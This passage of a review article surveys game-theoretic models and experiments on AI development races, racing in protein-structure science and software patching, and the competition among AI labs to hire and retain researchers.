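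The model also assumes that every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places the players in networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play becomes much less common, and the paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. Such networks may describe the wider AI industry, with its thousands of small firms, but they are less relevant to the handful of frontier labs, which all compete with each other.

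### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can, and determines the threshold of capability that is safe at any given time. While the more advanced firm is above this threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

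A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Suppose that one unit of its own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, one unit of the rival's lowers them at a rate of 1, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is constant, the firms behave in one of three ways:

- **Below a rate of 0.5, they race.** If both firms go at full speed, their profits grow faster by 0.5 than if both keep to the threshold. This outweighs the danger, so a promise to go slowly would not hold.
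- **Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace themselves.** Both would be better off keeping to the threshold. But a firm whose rival will race whatever happens loses 1 in growth by holding back, which is more than the danger costs it. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 1, they don't race indefinitely.** Even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing down for a while itself.

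Pacing doesn't require the firms to start level. A leader at the threshold can keep to it while the other firm catches up, and then the two advance together. In the middle range, firms keep to this arrangement because of the threat that breaking it will start a permanent race. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, and both firms carry on racing.

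Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain, but secrecy makes it harder. If a firm can hide its new models for six months, it can go at full speed while its rival keeps to the threshold, and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an external evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten this delay, which adds to Amodei's case for the same arrangement.

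In this model, more information makes firms safer because they keep adjusting their speed and can use the information to detect cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it usually makes teams more reckless, because each team chooses its safety level once and can use the information only to decide whether to gamble. Real labs train and release AI systems repeatedly, so the first model seems closer to their situation, unless they come to believe that one decisive breakthrough is near.

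### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its compute to use to make its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

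| | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single share that would best serve the three labs' joint interests. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would be a reason to go even slower, and what customers lose by waiting.

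Gan distinguishes two reasons why labs go faster than this. They are competing for the prize, and each lab gets all the benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the rest falls on its rivals. To compare the two, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. Under the common rule, the month has to cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to make up for getting the money later. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 is again for getting the money later, 0.5 comes from ignoring the rivals' share of the danger, and 7.5 comes from the contest.

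The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If labs first count all the danger they create, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. There is no single correct way to divide the gap because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger make each other stronger.

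One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it cuts its capability research to the level the rule would set, the other two still have a prize to win and still ignore most of the danger they cause. They slow down somewhat, cutting capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This is about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs made the first lab's cut. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

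Sharing every finding at once would work as well as the rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would weigh the full danger against the full benefit when deciding how much research to do, as the rule does. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, which brings back the reward for speed. The model also leaves out that shared findings would reach foreign competitors.

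Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still push labs to do more safety research. But if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, they would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

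These figures describe a hypothetical scenario, not any actual lab. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The 69 months is the model's result given these inputs.

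The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the contest can't explain the assumed speed at all, because labs would go faster than that without it. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but those figures aren't specific to a fast takeoff, for which the numbers would probably be higher.

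### How the number of firms changes the race

In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which an industry has a fixed pool of resources and each firm divides its part between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed.

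They also find a point beyond which firms race even though they expect building the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), from the school where two of the three economists work, that other firms are racing and a firm that stays out would suffer in any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This may explain why some executives warn about AI while building it, and ask for rules that would bind them. It doesn't show that they think this way, since someone who expected AI to be very profitable and wanted to look responsible would do the same.

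Below that number of firms, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because firms spend some of the extra on precautions. Above it, more resources make the race more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on how many firms there are.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm slowing down alone. In their account, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make rivals slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what each firm would have without it. In the main scenario, these two effects cancel out exactly, and only a large act of restraint has much influence. The models don't settle whether rivals would respond to a cautious lab, a question that matters greatly for policy.

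### Why most industries don't race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't usually skip safety trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this is because unsafe drugs are expensive for the companies that sell them. Customers avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, courts award damages, and regulators can impose penalties. Together, these pressures keep companies above a minimum level of safety while they compete.

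The same pressures apply to AI firms, but Askell and colleagues argue that they are weaker. A customer can't tell how safe a neural network is by inspecting it, and often the developer can't either. Many of the people harmed by a faulty system never bought it. The threat of a lawsuit also weakens once the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a firm that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

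Rapid progress can also make penalties for unsafe products less effective. Customers and courts can punish a bad product only after they have seen what it does, and if one system could put its owner years ahead, the race might be over by then. Penalties also matter less in the short race in Han and colleagues' game, where a player caught being unsafe loses that round's income. That is a serious penalty in a long race, but in the short race the player loses 4 when the prize is worth 100 per round, and the chance of getting caught has almost no effect on its behavior.

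Askell and colleagues are also unsure that AI firms gain much by being first. Followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that followers often do better than the first firm. The race may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish. Firms would then meet the same customers and rivals repeatedly and have a reputation to protect, which makes them more likely to cooperate on safety, especially if they trust each other and would lose little if a rival failed to do its part. Firms cooperate in this sense by keeping up an agreed level of precautions, and they can still compete on everything else.

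Their argument has no equations and no data on AI firms, so it can't establish how strong the floor is. But it does explain how a race to the bottom can be a danger in theory yet rare in practice. Most of the mathematical models leave out customers and courts or give them a small role, so they describe an industry in which little besides fear of disaster holds firms back.

### The assumptions that matter most

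In all of the formal models of AI races, a firm can go faster only by accepting more danger. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, since precautions such as OpenAI's new monitoring use computing power. But some precautions also improve the product. An AI system that reliably does what its user asks is safer and easier to sell, so a close rival might push a lab to take more precautions of this kind.

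Delay also helps only if safety researchers learn from the extra time. Gan notes that otherwise slowing down would only prolong the dangerous period, and even a common rule wouldn't require it.

The results depend heavily on the reward for being first. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by 2.5. If the contest were half as decisive, labs would spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. Leads in AI have been much shorter than a year. On Gan's figures, a sixteen-day lead, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 2025, would improve a lab's odds by about 4%.

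The models also assume that firms agree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms pace themselves if the risk is high enough, but in their model both firms know the risk and the safety threshold. Real labs disagree about these, and a lab that thought disaster very unlikely would presumably race even if its competitors were frightened.

A model can fit events without being confirmed by them. Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which applies similar ideas to the United States and China, cites the closure of safety teams at AI labs as evidence that the competitors are rationally choosing to spend as little on safety as they can. But a company may also close a team because of an internal quarrel, or move its members to other teams where they do the same work.

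The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are just as hard to interpret. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that share a fear of disaster. But when risk is in the middle range, the model allows either racing or pacing, so racing would have fit it too.

None of these models includes a testing window or a launch date. Gan's labs choose how much compute to spend on research, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues choose a safety level that nobody could measure from a real company's records. A lab could race in Gan's sense and still test each product for months. The most direct prediction for real firms, from Armstrong and colleagues, is that a leader takes fewer precautions as its nearest rival gets closer. Checking it would require a record, over many releases, of how far ahead each lab believed it was and how much safety work it did. The lead a lab believed it had may have been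 quite different from its lead on a public leaderboard.

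## Experiments with simulated races, and measured races outside AI

Formal models predict that firms take more risks when a rival is close, but they can't show that people behave this way. Researchers have tested this prediction by paying volunteers to race in a simulated industry. Economists have also measured real races in fields where records show the speed and quality of people's work.

### A simulated AI race

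Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the SAFE/UNSAFE game that Han and colleagues had studied mathematically. They recruited volunteers online and paired them to run imaginary companies racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

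Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points a round, and choosing Unsafe earned more. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losing players did not face. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

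Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

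The payoffs suggest why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference. The rules give these expected points for a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
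| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

One Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk. A sensible player would therefore take some risk in every group. In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so choosing Unsafe there is weak evidence that competition made players reckless.

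### Copying a rival and falling behind

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. They used logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals, and were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. In a model that adds up the separate effects of past choices and race position, the coefficient was 0.863, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and would turn an even chance of choosing Unsafe into a 70% chance. In fuller models, where the effect of one factor can depend on another, the coefficient was 0.640 or 0.607, depending on whether the model included the player's first-round choice. Both were statistically significant. In the type of model originally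 planned, which gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead went with slightly more risk-taking (coefficient +0.170). Without the first-round choice in the model, the −0.296 coefficient becomes −0.238 and is no longer significant.

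Part of the difficulty is that choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who like to take risks. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to keep doing so, although this too was only marginally significant in the fullest model. Fernández Domingos and Han call all these results exploratory and warn that they are associations, which don't isolate the effect of one choice on the next. Testing them would require a new experiment, ideally one that assigns some players to start behind.

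A more basic limit of the design is that every player had a rival. The experiment can show how people respond to what a competitor does, but not whether they would have been more careful without one. Testing that would have required a group of players who developed the technology alone.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes haste in AI worrying. As in the main version of the original model, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Setbacks also affected only winners, so a player who was behind could take risks to catch up with little to lose, whereas a lab in third place can still cause an accident. The players were individuals deciding within two minutes over a £2 prize, while a lab has managers, lawyers and safety staff who may disagree. Players could also see whether their rival had been safe. AI firms see when a rival launches a product, but they often have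 to guess how much testing it had.

### Giving up or gambling

Other experiments suggest that falling behind can instead lead players to do less research. In a typical patent-race experiment, players pay for research that brings them closer to a prize. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players choose between no research, a little and a lot. Players did the most research when they were level, less when ahead and the least when behind. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), in which stronger competition raised research spending by firms that were level but lowered it for those behind.

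Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested a theory that leaders would invest more than followers, and found that they did so only when the followers were a long way behind. Investment mostly didn't change with the gap between competitors as the theory predicted.

Tournament experiments measure risk-taking instead of effort. Fernández Domingos and Han, reviewing earlier studies, report that people often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. This makes sense for someone who is behind. If a player trails by ten points with one turn left and can take either five points for certain or a 20% chance of twenty, the gamble is worth fewer points on average but is the only way to win. In these studies, the effect also varies with the rules, the competitors' relative standing and whether they have won or lost before.

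These results are compatible because effort costs money even if the player loses, while in many tournaments a failed gamble leaves a trailing player no worse off. An AI firm that falls behind could give up, spend more on research or test its products less, and the experiments can't show which it would choose. They do suggest that a firm level with its rivals has a strong reason to try hard, and the frontier labs are close to level.

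### Racing to publish protein structures

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found many real races for patents, particularly in information technology. To test whether racing lowers quality, researchers also need a way to measure the quality of the work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found such a measure in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

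To do this, a team usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals give sharper data, and more time refining the model can improve its fit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the period studied. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality from the archive: how sharp the data are, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how many parts of the protein bend at unlikely angles. The archive calculates or checks these figures itself, so a team can't inflate them.

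The archive also records when a team took its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between these dates, which leaves out the often slow work of growing crystals.

Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if both worked on the same or nearly the same protein and the slower team had already deposited its structure when the faster team's became public. About 8% of the structures from ordinary labs were in such a race. This measure misses teams that gave up early and teams that hurried because they feared a rival who didn't exist. Hill and Stein therefore relied mainly on each protein's potential, since a promising protein should attract more competitors. They defined potential as the number of citations a protein's structure could be expected to earn, based on facts known beforehand, such as the species it came from and how many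 papers already discussed it.

The study compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6%. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a typical structure from the median to about the 24th percentile.

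Important proteins might be harder to work on, but accounting for protein size reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. As a stronger check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These researchers had less reason to race, and published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs.

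The quality of the structural-genomics groups' work also fell as a protein's potential rose, but much less steeply than in ordinary labs, which suggests that the difficulty of promising proteins doesn't fully explain the decline. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, and the gap grew with potential. Hill and Stein attribute this gap to competition, which they estimate made ordinary labs finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

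The structural-genomics groups also finished about a year sooner overall, mainly because they seldom wrote an accompanying paper. A shorter project therefore wasn't necessarily more careless, and a short testing window isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness either.

One comparison fits the argument less well, because structures in a known race took about five months less than others but were almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that their record of races is too imprecise to show the full effect. They find a larger effect when they estimate it using human proteins, which attract more competition. This method works only if competition is the sole reason structures of human proteins differ in quality, which is hard to prove.

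A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning the competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. This suggests that scientists facing competition shorten their projects far more than they reduce their checks, though people may not do what they say in a survey, and fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed this one.

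Even a moderate penalty for losing can make people hurry. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. They kept most of the credit, whereas in many formal models the loser gets nothing.

Other scientists eventually closed about three-quarters of the gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, judging by the best version of each structure. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and a team usually had to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide partly because it is hard to tell which later structures were meant to improve on earlier ones.

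Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid these races. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to determine the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, and scientists became secretive.

### When competition speeds up repairs

In software security, by contrast, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that competition made companies patch flaws sooner. Several companies' products often share the same flaw, and *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* examined whether the number of companies affected changed how long each took to issue a patch. Companies patched sooner when direct rivals shared the flaw, and also when the companies sharing it sold to a different market. One possible reason is that one company's patch draws attention to the flaw in the others' products.

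This is more compatible with Hill and Stein than it seems. *Competition and patching* measures quality by the time to patch, so working faster counts as doing better. It doesn't show that competitors' products had fewer flaws to begin with. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora and colleagues had shown why a company might release a product with more bugs and also invest more in fixing it. Competition could therefore lead companies to rush releases and also to patch them quickly.

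Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that companies released patches faster for severe flaws, and more slowly for flaws that CERT, a US centre that publishes security warnings, had not disclosed. A company has less reason to hurry with a repair if its customers don't know they need one.

### What decides the effect on quality, and how far it applies to AI

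Competition improves quality when better work earns a larger reward, soon enough to influence the people doing it. Measurable quality isn't enough. Protein structures have unusually good quality scores, yet teams still rushed because so much of the credit went to whoever published first. By contrast, a software company with an unpatched flaw has angry customers, and it can satisfy them only by fixing the flaw.

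Hill and Stein set out three conditions for their result to hold in another field. Competitors must agree on which projects are valuable, coming second must be much worse than coming first, and extra time must reliably improve the work. AI firms meet the first condition fairly well, since they chase many of the same benchmarks and customers. It is less certain that they meet the second. A protein's structure can be discovered only once, but an AI firm that launches second can take the lead with its next model a few weeks later. However, far more money depends on an AI launch than on a scientific paper.

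Whether the third condition holds depends on the type of fault. Another month of testing should help with faults that testers know how to look for, such as a model giving instructions for a dangerous task. It helps less with behaviour that appears only when people use the model for long periods, as OpenAI found with its long-running model in 2026.

The difficulty of repair varies in the same way. Evidence from software patching is the better guide to faults that customers notice in a hosted chatbot. Published model weights are more like a poor-quality crystal structure, because releasing a better version doesn't fix the copies already in use.

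Of these studies, Hill and Stein's is the most informative about AI firms, because it covers thousands of projects by professionals whose careers depended on the results. Its findings make it plausible that close competition would lead an AI firm to test less and release worse products. But they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI firms, since a scientist who rushes a protein structure doesn't face lawsuits, regulators or customers who can leave.

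## The contest to hire researchers: pay, moves and effects on the work

A leading AI researcher can gain tens of millions of dollars a year by changing employers, whereas a scientist who is first to publish a protein structure gains citations and perhaps a better job. Researchers train the models, design many of the tests and advise on when a model is ready, so competition to employ them could affect the quality of their work as well as their pay.

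### Why a few people are worth so much

Teams never publish much of what they learn while training a large model. Chinese engineers call this knowledge the "recipe", according to a 2026 report on AI hiring by 36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet. The recipe includes the model's size, the mixture of training data, the training methods and many small tricks. People learn it by working on very large training runs, and few companies have enough chips for those. One headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

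Training a model with a bad recipe is expensive. According to 36Kr, the computing for one full experiment on a large model costs tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes over 100 million (about $14 million). Frontier runs cost more. Suppose a run costs $100 million and has a 30% chance of failing so badly that the lab must repeat it. A researcher who cuts that chance to 20% saves the lab $10 million per run on average.

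That alone wouldn't justify the pay of about $75 million a year that Meta reportedly offered some researchers in 2025. But Meta also planned to spend up to $72 billion on AI facilities that year (Shibu, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*). A researcher who made those facilities just over 0.1% more productive would cover the cost.

Firms also bid to keep people away from their rivals. Ning Mingliang (2026), in an essay for the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that a firm considers how much it would lose if a competitor hired the same person. If a researcher would add $50 million to the firm's profits by joining it, but reduce them by $50 million by joining a rival, the firm should be willing to pay up to $100 million. High pay therefore partly reflects rivalry, and a lab with no competitors would pay less for the same skill.

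A firm that hires a researcher gains more than technical knowledge. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also lists judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. A prominent hire can attract several more researchers, and a departure can lead others to leave.

### Whether knowledge moves with people

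Economists call it "learning by hiring" when a firm gains knowledge by recruiting people from firms that already have it. 36Kr gives two examples from China. Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's work on models that handle images as well as text, joined ByteDance in 2024, and ByteDance soon made progress that led to its successful video model, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an moved from Zhipu to Moonshot, where he worked on training models to write software as agents, one of Zhipu's strengths. Both hires may have helped, but each company had many other researchers and might have made the same progress anyway.

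In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) looked for the effect across the economy. They used 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where companies had hired their AI workers from. For each company, they averaged the share of AI workers at the firms it had recruited from, giving more weight to firms that had supplied more of its hires. They tested whether companies that recruited from firms with a higher share of AI workers sold more than others with the same capital, materials and labour.

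They did, though the effect was small. Doubling the measure was associated with sales about a third of one percent higher. But AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for information technology staff in earlier studies. Wang and colleagues estimate that, relative to the number of workers, the benefit was two to three times as large as for traditional IT.

The gains came mainly from hiring out of firms that experimented quickly or had flat hierarchies, which seems to support the culture of fast trials that Ries recommended. But when Wang and colleagues included both traits in one model, only flatness remained statistically significant, and their measure of flatness is doubtful. They divide a firm's number of employees by its number of job levels, which can't exceed twelve. A huge company therefore counts as flat almost regardless of how it is organised, and the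 result may partly mean that people from large firms bring useful experience.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mapped workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of firms received 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But in the United States, only about 73% of the most central firms in the AI network kept that status from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other workers.

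Firms that became much more central were later worth about 10% more than similar firms, although the evidence for higher earnings was weak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects might attract both staff and investors, so hiring may not have raised the firms' value. Both studies measure gains only for listed companies, and their data end in 2022 and 2023. The studies support the general idea of learning by hiring, but provide little evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic gains from one researcher.

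Companies try to stop departing staff from taking knowledge to rivals. Google DeepMind has reportedly enforced non-compete clauses that keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. A lead in AI can last a few weeks, so even a six-month delay makes knowledge of a lab's methods less valuable. Some knowledge leaks before anyone resigns. 36Kr found candidates describing their teams' methods in job interviews. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

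### What Meta offered in 2025

In the spring of 2025, developers gave Meta's Llama 4 model a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg began recruiting for a new "superintelligence" team. That June, Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered many OpenAI staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in yearly pay (Nolan, 2025, *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*).

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, disputed Altman's claim. Ning reports that a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. Stone said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the large offers were real.

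The reported packages mostly fit Meta's version. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) describes offers of up to $300 million over four years in salary, shares and bonuses, with some offers paying more than $100 million in the first year. Altman could therefore have been roughly right about the amount but wrong to call all of it a signing bonus. The median research scientist at Meta earned about $400,000 a year, so a $300 million package paid almost 190 times as much per year.

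Two offers were widely reported. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, joined Meta for a reported $200 million over several years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years but joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The terms he accepted are unknown. Most of these figures come from unnamed sources or from executives at rival companies, and both groups may have reasons to exaggerate.

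Pay had been rising long before Meta's campaign. DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, and by 2017 the best-paid AI specialists earned around $500,000. In China, pay has also risen for people well below the top. 36Kr found that doctoral interns in the most important teams can earn 5,000 yuan (about $700) a day, whereas two years earlier they averaged 10,000 yuan a month.

Reports of top pay in China differ. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the highest annual packages at 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million. 36Kr describes packages of over 100 million yuan for a few people at each company. Both rely partly on recruiters, so their figures are only rough.

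### Paying people to stay, and buying whole teams

Employers often pay researchers in shares that vest over several years, meaning the shares gradually become the employee's own. If a $40 million grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after one year gives up $30 million. Meta offered to compensate recruits for the shares they would lose by leaving, which removes much of that incentive to stay.

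Rivals responded with faster vesting. OpenAI shortened the vesting schedule for new employees, and *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes special stock awards at Google that vest sooner than usual. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it also means that employees soon have less to lose by leaving. If a $40 million award vests evenly over two years, a person who leaves after one year gives up $20 million, and a person who leaves after two gives up nothing.

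OpenAI has also paid people to stay. According to Nolan, it offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop researchers joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Later reports describe retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Chinese chip firms spread their rewards more widely. Stan (2026), in *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares*, reports that Cambricon granted shares to 85% of its workforce and AMEC to more than 97%.

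A company in a hurry can hire a whole team at once through an acqui-hire, in which it pays for a start-up mainly to obtain its staff. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some of its researchers. In 2025 Google made a similar deal worth $2.4 billion with Windsurf, which made AI coding tools. Both licences were non-exclusive, so the start-ups could still use their technology or license it to others. Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

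These deals give the buyer a team that already works well together, without having to build one. Employees who stay behind can do badly, and Ning warns that their share options may end up worthless. The benefit to the buyer may also be brief. Shazeer, for example, left Google again less than two years after the Character.AI deal.

### Who is gaining staff

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki compiled public information in August 2026 and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports these ratios of arrivals to departures:

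| Lab | Period | People joining for each person leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

DeepMind's figure is for 2026 and its rivals' figures are for 2025, so they aren't directly comparable. The ratios also depend heavily on growth. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. Suppose two labs each start a year with 1,000 people and lose 100 of them, so employees are equally likely to leave either lab. A lab growing by 27% must hire 370 people, or 3.7 for each departure, while one growing by 152% must hire 1,620, or about 16 for each departure.

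Zeki found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over the past year specialised in large language models or systems that combine text with images and other data, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but DeepMind may have gained such specialists if it hired many more people than it lost. For example, if it hired 200 people and lost 100, about 31 of the arrivals and 19 of the departures would be specialists. It would have gained twelve, although they would make up a smaller share of the lab.

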